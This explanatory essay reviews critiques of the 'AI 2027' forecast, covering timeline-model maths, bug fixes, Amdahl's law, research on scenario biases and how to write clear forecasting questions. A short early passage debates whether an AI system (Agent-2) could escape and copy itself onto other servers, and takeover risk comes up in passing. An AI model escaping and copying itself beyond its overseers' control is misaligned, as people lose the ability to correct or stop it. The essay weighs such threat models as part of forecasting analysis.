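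*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a forum post, sorts its complaints into core disagreements and minor details. One core disagreement is with the claim that AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. The author, who has worked in software, thinks that companies mostly lose time to poor organisation and to deciding what to build, and that AI coding tools don't fix either. The author also finds it plausible that AI could leave most of OpenBrain's researchers with nothing useful to do, but would expect this decades after the scenario's date of June 2027. These objections concern a part of the forecast that the rest depends on, since a much slower start would delay everything that follows.

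Some objections to a scenario's minor details barely affect its plot. One critic doubts that Agent-2 could escape and copy itself, because so few servers could run it and their owners would notice, but adds that this "doesn't affect the scenario much". A commenter replied that if OpenBrain owns about 15% of the world's AI computing power and could run a million copies, one copy needs only around one ten-millionth of the world's AI chips, so many places could host it. The critic was probably wrong about the servers, but this makes little difference to the argument. The critic has also never seen the White House set up a committee and hold a vote within a month, but suggests that the president might just consult nine people informally, which would leave the plot intact.

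### Does the storytelling do the persuading?

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, a critique written with help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that narrative technique "is really carrying the weight". They noticed that the story introduces five AI systems, each much more impressive than the last, with very little explanation of how anyone builds the later ones. When the explanation gets difficult, the viewpoint moves to the president and his advisers, who have seen a demonstration and agree that AGI is close, and the reader doesn't learn why the new system works.

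Marcus thinks more highly of the timelines appendix, which he calls thoughtful. He says it makes a decent argument that superhuman coding could arrive in 2027, but he complains that the story goes much further than the appendix and that readers remember the story.

He also tries to show how unlikely the story is by supposing, very generously in his view, that eight critical steps are independent and each have a 5% chance. That gives a combined chance of about four in a hundred billion. But the steps clearly aren't independent, since an AI that can automate research would make several of the later ones easier. If the first step has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the combined chance is about 1%, which is still low but hundreds of millions of times higher than his figure. His calculation also covers only one route to a takeover.

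One of his own forecasts now looks wrong. He expected AI agents like the story's first one to spend years as demos that developers were still debugging, but by June 2026 the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) described AI as having already transformed software development. His criticism of the later agents doesn't depend on that forecast and is still good. Readers need a reason to believe that people can build Agent-4, and the pace of the plot isn't one.

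The AI Futures Project concedes that a scenario doesn't show which parts its writers are confident about, because it's awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in the middle of a story. A scenario also doesn't show which details its conclusions depend on, so debates can get stuck on trivia. The project recommends footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements, and AI 2027 has many of them. These help readers who open them, but other readers can't tell from the story which sentences to doubt.

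The project also warns writers about the simulation heuristic, a tendency to think that events are more likely when they are easy to imagine. Someone who has spent a year on a scenario can imagine it very easily, and so may overestimate how likely it is.

### Experiments on detail and judgement

Marcus briefly mentions the best-known experiment on this subject. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda as bright, outspoken and concerned about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second answer. That answer cannot be more likely than the first, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

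Another experiment in the same paper is closer to AI forecasting. In July 1982 the researchers questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and this suspension would also happen. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

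Analysts who saw the longer forecast gave it more than three times the probability that the other group gave the shorter one, although the longer forecast can't be more likely. The invasion gave them a reason why relations might break down, while the other group had to think of one themselves. No individual analyst was inconsistent, since each saw only one version.

The result also doesn't show which estimate was closer to the truth. Perhaps the first group overlooked Poland and guessed too low. Similarly, someone who becomes more worried about an AI takeover after reading AI 2027 may have learned about a danger they hadn't considered, or may just have been swayed by a vivid story. To find out, they could try to name the new fact or argument that changed their mind and ask whether it would have persuaded them without the story.

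Leaving possibilities out has the opposite effect. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a branching diagram of reasons a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. People who saw the whole diagram put about 8% of failures under "all other problems".

The researchers then removed three of the named branches for some participants. Based on the answers from the full diagram, these participants should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14%. With a different three branches missing, they should have put 61% there but put only 23%. Experienced mechanics also gave too little weight to what the diagram left out.

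AI 2027 has two detailed branches, and both begin with an intelligence explosion in 2027. There is no third branch in which a war or a market crash delays everything, and readers may underestimate the likelihood of such futures just because they haven't seen one. AI 2040 has more branches, but a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement said they left out the American government taking over the AI companies. The commenter thought this politically quite likely, and doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

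Tversky and Koehler (1994) connect the two effects in *Support Theory*, arguing that people judge an event to be more probable when its description spells out the ways it could happen. In one study, students estimated on average that 58% of American deaths had natural causes. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. The figure for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when the researchers separated accidents, homicide and the rest. The two detailed totals add up to 126%, so at least one of them must be too high.

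Either side of an argument about AI can make its forecast sound more likely by listing specific ways it could come true. A sceptic, for example, could list a dozen ways for AI progress to stall. A reader who has seen only one side's list should therefore consider the other side's before estimating a probability.

Researchers have also tested whether working through scenarios improves forecasts, and the results have been discouraging. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan. Many then gave so much probability to so many outcomes that their totals went well over 100%. The most open-minded experts, who had been the better forecasters, were affected most, and their accuracy got worse.

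Paul Schoemaker (1993) reported a more encouraging result in *Multiple Scenario Development*. Business students who had worked with several scenarios generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is usually an improvement because people's ranges tend to be too narrow. Neither researcher tested anything quite like AI 2027, which is one long story with numerical forecasts attached. But their results suggest that scenarios are better for helping people consider neglected possibilities than for helping them judge how likely those possibilities are. Forecasters could at least avoid the error that Tetlock found by checking that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 100%.

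### Several contrasting scenarios

Writing several conflicting scenarios can stop a single story from dominating. The Government Office for Science wrote five about AI in 2030 for British officials to test their policies against.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Jobs | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses in certain roles and sectors | Protections contain most harms |
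| Open Frontier | Beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Considerable losses | Protections struggle with many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Some losses, many new roles | Systems are mostly secure |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Widespread losses | Systems are generally safe |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses | Misaligned systems pose severe risks |

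AI is equally capable in the first two scenarios, but it does much more damage in Open Frontier, where criminals and hostile states can get powerful models cheaply. A single story can't show this difference. By comparing the rows, an official can see that a slowdown in AI progress wouldn't necessarily make the country safe.

To choose scenarios for an earlier edition, the office worked with more than 70 experts in 2023. It picked five major uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed those that seemed incoherent or implausible, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative from the remaining 13. The 2026 edition uses six uncertainties, with the effect on jobs as a separate one, and scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all of them.

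Five scenarios still leave out most combinations, so they reduce the problem of missing branches but don't remove it. The office admits that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to wider use. AI could instead become very capable while laws, costs or public distrust kept most organisations from using it much, so fewer people would lose their jobs. An official who tested an employment policy only against the five scenarios might never consider this. *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, by the European think tank CFG, partly addresses the same problem by giving each of its own five scenarios two endings.

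The British scenarios also leave out any new action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and think through what would change. This makes them useful for planning but unreliable as forecasts, because a government that saw mass unemployment coming would presumably respond.

The office gives no probabilities for its scenarios, and says that they aren't predictions and that the real future will contain elements of each. Events can therefore hardly prove the set wrong. If AI progress slows, Slow Burn and Open Frontier will look accurate, and if it accelerates rapidly, Take-Off will. A critic can still say that a scenario is incoherent or that an important one is missing, but can't accuse the office of overconfidence in any of them.

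The report's list of key findings is easier to criticise, because it does contain forecasts. One is that a few companies will probably still dominate the most advanced AI in 2030. In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the top instead, so the office apparently considers that scenario less likely than not. An official who reads only the five stories would not know this.

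## How can a forecast's mechanism be tested without its story?

Two of the most detailed criticisms of AI 2027 barely mention its plot, and readers can follow both without knowing it. A physicist who writes under the name titotal criticized the timelines model, which estimates when an AI company will have a superhuman coder. Steve Newman, a software developer, questioned whether AI could then make AI research hundreds of times faster.

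### Doublings that speed up

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that AI's time horizon on software tasks was doubling at regular intervals. The timelines model extends this trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. It starts in early 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, and its central estimate for the next doubling is 4.5 months.

Lifland told AXRP that the original model gave 45% weight to doublings that each take the same amount of time, 45% to doublings that speed up, and 10% to doublings that slow down. In the version that speeds up, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

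If the first doubling takes d months, and each later one takes r times as long as the one before it, then n doublings take

d + dr + dr² + … + drⁿ⁻¹ = d(1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r).

When r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so even an unlimited number of doublings takes only d ÷ (1 − r) months. With d = 4.5 and r = 0.9, that is 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value.

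The table shows how long AI would take to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, if the first doubling always takes 4.5 months. It leaves out any help that AI gives to AI research, which the model adds separately.

| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Starting from one hour | Starting from one second | Time for unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 25 months | 29 months | 30 months |
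| 90% | 31 months | 41 months | 45 months |
| 92% | 34 months | 48 months | 56 months |
| 95% | 39 months | 62 months | 90 months |
| 99% | 47 months | 92 months | 450 months |
| 100% (constant) | 49 months | 103 months | No limit |

If every doubling takes the same time, starting from a horizon of one second instead of one hour adds more than four years to the forecast. It adds only ten months if each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, as in the original model. Peter Johnson complained that, under the model, even an absurdly weak system would soon become a human-level AI. According to titotal, Johnson reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and its most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. On the accelerating curve alone, that 60-billion-fold cut delays a 2,000-hour horizon by about 11 months, compared with more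 than 13 years under constant doublings.

The formula also stops working once the horizon is infinite. When titotal calculated the horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number, which makes no sense as a length of time. titotal accepted that this doesn't refute the model, because the simulation stops using the curve once the horizon is long enough. But using a curve that behaves so oddly requires good reasons.

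In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and colleagues (2025) argued that Johnson's test changed one input while wrongly holding another fixed. If doublings get faster as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable system should have a much longer doubling time. For example, if the doubling that starts at one hour takes 4.5 months, tracing the 90% curve backwards implies that a system with a one-second horizon would need nearly 16 months for its first doubling. It would need about 142 months in total to reach 2,000 hours, longer than with constant doublings.

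That is a good answer to the sloth objection, but the date still depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. The original model used a wide range for the first doubling, from 2.5 to 9 months, but fixed the reduction at 10%. Lifland soon updated the model to include a range for the reduction too.

The accelerating curve also makes other disagreements matter less, such as how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought it would need about ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would do. Starting from 15 minutes and counting 2,000 working hours a year, a horizon with a constant doubling time reaches Jurkovic's level after about 45 months and Lifland's after 73, a gap of 28 months. With the accelerating curve, the figures are 29 and 37 months, a gap of 8.

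### Why would the doublings get faster?

titotal's main objection was that the forecasters had given few good reasons for this curve. One of their arguments turned out to point the wrong way. They had noted that companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after training them, and took this as a sign of acceleration. But if the delay before release is shrinking, release dates crowd together and make progress look faster than it really was. Lifland and colleagues conceded that this argument was flawed and that the others were underdeveloped.

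They still defend two of them. One is that an AI better than humans at every task would have an infinite time horizon, since it could do anything a human could, however long the human took. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must speed up at some point.

Lifland supported this by imagining a human coder sped up 100 times. If an ordinary coder has a 2% chance of finishing a very long task in the time allowed, the fast coder can make 100 attempts in that time. The fast coder's chance of success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, if the attempts are independent and the coder can tell which one worked. An 80% time horizon could therefore be infinite even if luck plays a large part.

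The argument doesn't show when the horizon's growth will start to speed up. The horizon could double at a constant rate for years and accelerate only when AI is about to overtake humans at everything. Lifland thinks such a sudden change is conceivable but unlikely. He also accepts that even a superintelligence might have a very long but finite horizon, in which case it's much less clear that growth has to speed up at all.

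The other argument is about skills. Lifland told AXRP that going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks means learning many separate things, whereas an AI that can handle a hundred-year project already has most of what it needs for a five-hundred-year one. It can plan, notice its mistakes and change course, and any improvement in those skills helps at many points in the project. titotal expected the opposite for today's AI because it learns from huge numbers of examples, and the internet has many tutorials for short programming jobs but far fewer complete records of year-long projects.

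To make his intuition more precise, Lifland estimated how hard each doubling would be compared with the others before seeing what his answers would imply for the model. His estimates suggested that the curve speeds up too much at short horizons, since he expects substantial acceleration to begin only with tasks that take humans weeks or months. He kept the curve's formula because he found no other that was about as simple and fitted his estimates better. Making the estimates first guards against choosing numbers to get a particular date, but they are still one person's impression.

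### Running the model backwards

Progress in the model also accelerates because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. The forecasters applied this speedup to every version of the curve, including the one with a constant doubling time. The AI R&D progress multiplier starts at about 1.1, and Lifland's central estimate for its value when a superhuman coder arrives was 8.5.

titotal tested this part by running the simulation backwards from 2025. The multiplier fell to about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that researchers made slower progress with AI than they would have made without it. That contradicted the forecasters' own view that AI had helped a little.

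Lifland and colleagues traced the problem to a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code set the multiplier to the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06.

Lifland had meant to apply that method only to the part of the multiplier above 1, which gives a much lower figure:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

The bug made research too slow in the past and too fast in the future. Fixing it moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months.

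Other corrections prompted by titotal and Johnson, and a few the team made on its own, moved the date much further. With Lifland's inputs, the median went from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500 and called changes of this size normal in such a young field. That may be true, but it also means readers should never have put much weight on the original figure.

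To check the repaired multiplier, the team collected estimates of how much earlier AI systems had sped up research. Six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, gave an average of 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The repaired formula roughly matched these estimates, so the forecasting model is now consistent with what its authors believe about the past. Those beliefs could be wrong, since nobody had measured the multiplier.

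The repair also made the accelerating curve fit METR's past time horizons much better, while the curve with a constant doubling time fit the earliest ones worse. Lifland and colleagues admitted that this was partly luck, because they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it.

A good fit to METR's series is weak evidence because the series had only 11 points. titotal found two formulas that fitted them almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by giving reasons to ignore particular points. Their predicted arrival times for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. Lifland and colleagues liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

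titotal also discovered that a curve the team had shared widely didn't come from the model. Its caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. The team later found a separate bug in the code that drew it. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had used the graph to argue that new AI systems were keeping up with the forecast. Lifland and colleagues replied that the real model's central curve was lower in 2025, so the new results would have looked even better against it. That may be right, but readers could hardly judge for themselves while they had the wrong curve.

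### Did the date depend on the model?

The AI Futures Project had said that it relied more on another forecast. That forecast estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then adds time for the differences between a benchmark and real work. titotal examined the code and found that the simulation used date ranges each forecaster had entered by hand, not the curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores. Lifland and colleagues said that the curve had informed those dates, but they largely agreed that the RE-Bench section had no point and left it out of their next model.

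Some people thought none of this mattered much to AI 2027. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, commented on Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025). He compared the timelines model to a rough calculation that a blogger might do to check that an idea isn't crazy, and doubted that more than a few people on the team had based their beliefs on it. Another commenter replied that most people they had talked to outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the models hadn't generated the story.

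Kokotajlo thought Habryka was underselling the models. The median that set the story's date was based partly on a crude early version of the RE-Bench forecast. Later modelling and new evidence pushed his median back to 2028. The team left the story as it was, but he said they would have rewritten it if the model had convinced them 2027 wasn't plausible.

The model served as a check on the date, and a check is useful only if it would have caught a mistake. This model had a bug that made progress too fast. One author estimated that it had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario, and said that no one who reviewed it before publication had raised titotal's objections. The corrected version still gives about a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, so the team might well have kept the date. But the original model's agreement with the story gave readers little reason to believe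 the story.

### What the later model changed

After this exchange, the AI Futures Project put more weight on accelerating doublings. Lifland told AXRP that he now gives them a 90% probability. He also uses a wide range of possible rates of acceleration, some so small that they make little difference. For example, if each doubling takes 99% as long as the last, AI's time horizon grows from one hour to 2,000 hours in 47 months instead of 49.

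The later model relates the time horizon to "effective compute", the computing power used to train the leading AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. Its central estimate is that each doubling of the horizon needs 8% fewer tenfold increases in effective compute than the one before. An infinite number of doublings would then need 12.5 times as many tenfold increases as the first doubling, compared with ten times in the original.

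The calendar date depends on how quickly companies can supply that compute. Lifland expects growth in AI investment, chip production and research staff to slow within a few years unless AI has automated a lot of work by then. Two people could therefore agree on the curve and still disagree about the date by many years. A critic who knows about chip factories can test the assumption about compute supply without any view on what skills a long project needs.

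### Amdahl's law

The other criticism begins where the timelines model ends. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Newman examined the takeoff supplement, which forecasts how quickly AI will improve once it has automated coding. Amdahl's law comes from computer engineering and describes how much faster a job gets when only part of it speeds up. If a share u of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes s times faster, then

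overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (u + (1 − u) ÷ s).

However large s becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ u. If half the work stays at human speed, the whole job can go at most twice as fast.

The takeoff supplement has two milestones between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. A superhuman AI researcher does the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than the best human. The table combines the supplement's central estimates, as Newman reports them, with the limits that follow from Amdahl's law.

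| Milestone | AI R&D progress multiplier | Most work that could stay at human speed | Time to the next milestone without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% | 3.4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 4% | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.05% | – |

Even these limits assume that the rest of the work takes no time. If 0.2% of the work stayed at human speed, the rest would have to go about 500 times faster to produce a multiplier of 250.

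The times without AI help add up to about 117 years. If each stage ran at the multiplier in its own row, the total would be about 22 months, or less if the multiplier rose during each stage, as the forecast expects. But if 2% of the work always stayed at human speed, the multiplier could never exceed 50 and the total would be more than three years. At 10%, the total would be about 12 years. These sums are rough because medians don't add up neatly, but even a small share of work that AI can't speed up would make the total much longer.

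Newman thought some such work would probably remain. AI companies also collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check that models are safe. Some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. He noted that engineers often start running into Amdahl's law when they try to make something just twice as fast.

The supplement already addressed this. Suppose carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't make it faster. Research could still more than double in speed if AI chose much better experiments, because researchers would then need fewer of them. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but good judgement can reduce that amount. Newman replied that research involves too many different activities for this to work everywhere, and that AI would probably learn to choose good experiments only after learning to carry them out.

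### Greenblatt's reply

In a comment the AI Futures Project later endorsed, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than the best human researchers, so if any important task still had to wait for a human, the company wouldn't have reached that milestone. He asked Newman to imagine a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster than normal. Pure mathematics, he argued, would surely advance more than a thousand times faster, even though it too involves many different kinds of work. He concluded that the variety of tasks couldn't be the obstacle.

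In another exchange in the same thread, Newman supposed that AI research consists of 200 activities, and that AI provides no real help with ten of them, which make up 1% of the work. Progress could then be at most 100 times faster. A commenter replied that if AI were only as good as humans at those ten activities but did them 30 times faster, the limit would rise to 3,000 times. Newman answered that AI might be so bad at some tasks that speed wouldn't help, since a huge number of fast systems that choose poor experiments might be of little use.

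Greenblatt thought computing power could be a real obstacle, because AI research, unlike pure mathematics, needs experiments that run on scarce chips. An AI may have to wait for results however fast it thinks. If experiments took up 20% of the time and couldn't go any faster, progress could speed up at most fivefold. But if AI chose and designed experiments so well that it needed only a hundredth as many, that limit would rise to 500-fold.

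Greenblatt considered improvements of this size possible. He guessed that the best employee of an AI company uses computing power about ten times as well as the median one. An AI that surpassed the best employee by twice that gap would then use it 100 times as well as that employee. This assumes that the benefits of good judgement keep growing at the same rate far beyond human ability, which Greenblatt thought reasonable because he saw no sign of a slowdown within the human range. Someone could partly test his tenfold figure by giving researchers of different ability the same research problem and the same amount of computing power. The extrapolation beyond the best humans is much harder to check.

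In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Newman acknowledged that he had misunderstood what "superhuman AI researcher" meant. He still found the very high multipliers hard to accept, but conceded that his intuition might be wrong.

Newman's objection still applies in a different form, because defining a milestone as free of bottlenecks doesn't remove them in practice. If some research tasks are unusually hard to automate, the superhuman AI researcher will arrive later. By the end of the discussion, Newman agreed that his real disagreement was probably about how long the AI researcher would take to arrive, or how much a superhuman coder would speed up research before then.

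A superhuman coder can leave much of the other work to humans, so Amdahl's law does apply to it. Greenblatt agreed, but wasn't sure that this would change the overall forecast much. If the coder's multiplier were 2 instead of 5, the stage that takes 3.4 years without AI help would take about 20 months instead of eight, and the total would rise from 22 months to about 34. An extra year would matter a great deal to a government trying to respond, but the takeoff would still be fast. It could matter much more if the 19-year and 95-year estimates are too low.

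Newman also suggested watching which research tasks AI speeds up. If it speeds up a steadily growing range of tasks, even modestly, the problems he raised probably aren't holding progress back. If it greatly speeds up a few tasks while the rest hardly change, the forecast is probably too optimistic. This test first requires a list of everything that goes into building a better AI model, and Newman knew of no serious attempt to make one.

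Lifland remains uncertain about this feedback loop. He told AXRP that better AI can do more research, but further improvements also become harder to find. He thinks a takeoff of a year or less is very plausible on the team's estimates, and he links its speed to when coding is automated. If automating coding takes surprisingly little computing power and algorithmic progress, the remaining steps probably need little too. By the same reasoning, a late superhuman coder would suggest a slower takeoff, so evidence about coding bears on both the date of automation and the speed of takeoff.

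### What these checks can't reach

Anyone who can run a model can remove one of its assumptions. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* (2025) describes how its author, before reading titotal's critique, set the chance of accelerating doublings to about zero because the idea looked suspicious. titotal compared Lifland's RE-Bench forecast with and without AI speeding up research. Without the speedup, the median date for a superhuman coder was four years later but the most likely date was about the same, so comparing only the most likely dates would have missed the effect.

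Changing a number slightly can give false reassurance, so a useful test includes values that could change the answer. When fitting their RE-Bench curve, the forecasters assumed that AI scores would eventually level off at 2.0. They also tried limits from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the forecast barely changed. But they were predicting when AI would reach 1.5, their estimate for the best humans, and every limit they tried was high enough to guarantee that it would. As titotal pointed out, a limit of 1.4 would have meant that AI never reached that score.

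Extreme inputs and past data can expose a bad formula, but they reveal little about factors the model leaves out. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was later than his models' medians, mainly because he thought the missing factors were more likely to cause delays. Past data also can't test the estimate of 95 years between a superintelligent AI researcher and superintelligence, because nobody has built either. Newman found the argument for that estimate confusing and cited it as an example of the many guesses the model combines.

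A model can also pass every test and still measure the wrong thing. AI might reach a very long time horizon on well-defined programming tasks and remain poor at deciding which research is worth doing. Neither mechanism bears on the AI's goals. A critic who proved that the superhuman coder won't arrive until 2035 would have shown that people have more time to prevent a takeover, but not that the AI would be safe.

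## When is a threshold precise enough to be judged?

Decision analysts, who study how people should choose under uncertainty, have a test for whether an event is clear enough to forecast. Ronald Howard, one of the field's founders, called it the clarity test. It involves an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every future fact, including every measurement and document, but doesn't know what the forecaster had in mind. The event passes if the clairvoyant could say whether it happened without asking what anything meant.

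"Rain in London on Friday" fails the test because the clairvoyant would have to ask which part of London and whether a few drops count. "At least 1 millimetre of rain at Heathrow's weather station on Friday, local time" passes. The result doesn't depend on how likely or important the event is, or on whether anyone could find out what happened, since the clairvoyant knows things that nobody else does.

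Some questions need very little clarification. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the forecasting company FutureSearch, treats "When will Anthropic IPO?" as already unambiguous. The question could still refer to either the day Anthropic prices its shares or the day trading starts, but those days are usually close together, so the difference would matter only for a bet with a deadline between them. The guide recommends extra rules once a question involves a threshold, a source or a deadline, and suggests naming the document or announcement that would prove the event happened.

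Lehner, Michelson and colleagues point out in *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts* that research on forecasting is effectively limited to events defined well enough to judge whether they occurred. So even good evidence that some people forecast accurately may not apply to the vague claims that make up much of the debate about AI.

### Turning a vague claim into a question

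A clairvoyant judging the claim that "AI will transform programming by 2028" would first have to ask whether "by 2028" includes 2028, whether "programming" means the work or the jobs, and how much change counts as a transformation.

If the person who made the claim was thinking mainly about jobs, one possible question is whether the United States will have at least 20% fewer software developers in May 2028 than in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The question also needs some rules for judging the answer.

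| Part of the question | Rule | Argument it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Employed software developers, down by at least 20% | Whether a small fall is enough |
| Source | The first figures published from the bureau's annual survey of occupations | Whether job adverts or news of layoffs count |
| Date | The May 2028 figures, whenever they come out | Whether "by 2028" includes 2028 |
| Changed job categories | Use the bureau's own conversion from old categories to new ones | Whether a renamed job has disappeared |
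| Missing figures | Cancel the question if there are none by the end of 2029 | Which other source to use instead |

The rule about missing figures addresses a common way for questions to fail. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents turn news articles and company reports into forecasting questions. The agents first write "proto-questions", which have a clear general meaning but are too imprecise to judge, and then add criteria. Other agents check the results for ambiguity and for whether anyone could find the answer. Of 14,073 questions, 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates.

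An expert then tried to answer 100 of the remaining questions by hand and decided that three should be cancelled. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the rules for the other two didn't publish the required information. On Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions, about 8% have had to be cancelled.

It can also be hard to confirm that something didn't happen. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organisations to a sanctions list by the end of 2025. Such additions may get no press coverage, whereas everyone would have heard about a US attack on Greenland. Some of the agents got the answer wrong because they relied on web searches. The rules for judging a forecast about an obscure event should therefore name the database to check.

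### What the conversion loses

The employment question is much clearer than the original claim, but its answer could mislead. If AI made programmers so productive that companies hired more of them, the work might change completely and the answer would still be no. If a recession made companies lay off a quarter of their developers, the answer would be yes even if AI had nothing to do with it. The bureau also pools about three years of survey responses, so a sudden collapse in 2027 might not fully show up in the 2028 figures.

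Adding "because of AI" to the question would restore the missing cause, but the clairvoyant would then have to ask how many developers there would have been without AI, and no statistics agency measures that number.

The questions that matter most to decision-makers are often too broad to forecast rigorously. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, calls this the "rigor-relevance trade-off." Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights* describes the company's solution, which is to ask a cluster of precise questions about different aspects of the same topic. A cluster about programming might cover employment, starting salaries, the share of new code written by AI and the time companies take to release a product.

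A cluster of questions loses less of the original meaning than any single one. But if AI writes nearly all new code and employment hardly changes, people who expected a transformation and people who didn't can both say they were right. To prevent this, they would have to agree beforehand on how to combine the answers, for example that three of the four must be yes.

A question can also be completely clear and still not be worth asking. Bosse and colleagues had outside forecasters review 149 of their questions, and the reviewers judged 17% answerable but trivial or uninteresting. Whether a question matters depends on what somebody wants to know or decide. In a forecast like AI 2027, a threshold matters if other parts of the forecast depend on it.

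### An easy threshold that supports little

The AI Futures Project forecast that when the polling firm Gallup asks Americans in 2027 about the country's most important problem, just 4% will say AI. Critics expected a stronger public reaction to AI systems that can hack by themselves, but the Project stood by its forecast, arguing that the most frightening capabilities would stay secret and that the poll's results are hard to change. Climate change, which worries many people, had scored 1% the month before the Project replied.

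This claim is easier to judge than most claims about AI because Gallup asks people every month what the country's most important problem is. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone in July 2026 and sorted their answers into categories. Climate change and other environmental problems together got 1%. AI had no separate category, and the nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", got less than 0.5%.

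Even so, the forecast doesn't quite pass the clarity test. Gallup could put the answer "AI is taking our jobs" under technology or under unemployment. The forecast also gives no month in 2027, and results can change quickly. According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the share of people naming an economic problem was 28% in July 2026, 38% in August and 31% in September. In the *AI 2027* scenario, 20% of Americans name AI in October 2027, after the leak about Agent-4, so the 4% must refer to an earlier month.

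The forecasters could easily fix these gaps by naming a month and counting every answer that mentions AI. They would also need to allow for sampling error. Gallup's margin of four percentage points applies to results near 50%. For a result of 4% from the same sample, the margin is about 1.6 points, so a result of 5% would hardly count against the forecast.

But even if the forecast were perfectly worded, its outcome would be weak evidence about whether AI will take over. If 10% of Americans named AI in the spring of 2027, OpenBrain could still automate its research that summer. The forecast has some relevance, because public alarm might push the government to step in sooner.

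The poll is also a poor measure of that alarm, because people who worry about AI may still think something else is worse. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a separate Gallup finding that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

### An important threshold that is hard to observe

AI 2027's claim that AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 is important to the forecast because the later multipliers of 4 and 50 come from the same process. Those multipliers would be much harder to believe if AI had barely helped researchers by early 2026.

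The scenario defines this multiplier of 1.5 fairly carefully. The multiplier includes the time experiments take, so faster typing doesn't count unless research as a whole gets faster. The scenario also attributes only about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. A multiplier of 1.5 would therefore make overall AI progress only about 25% faster, so a critic with evidence of a 25% speedup should check whether it refers to algorithmic progress or overall progress.

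The definition uses a week of research without AI for comparison, but that week never happens. Even a clairvoyant who knew everything about the real future couldn't give the multiplier until someone explained how to estimate the missing week.

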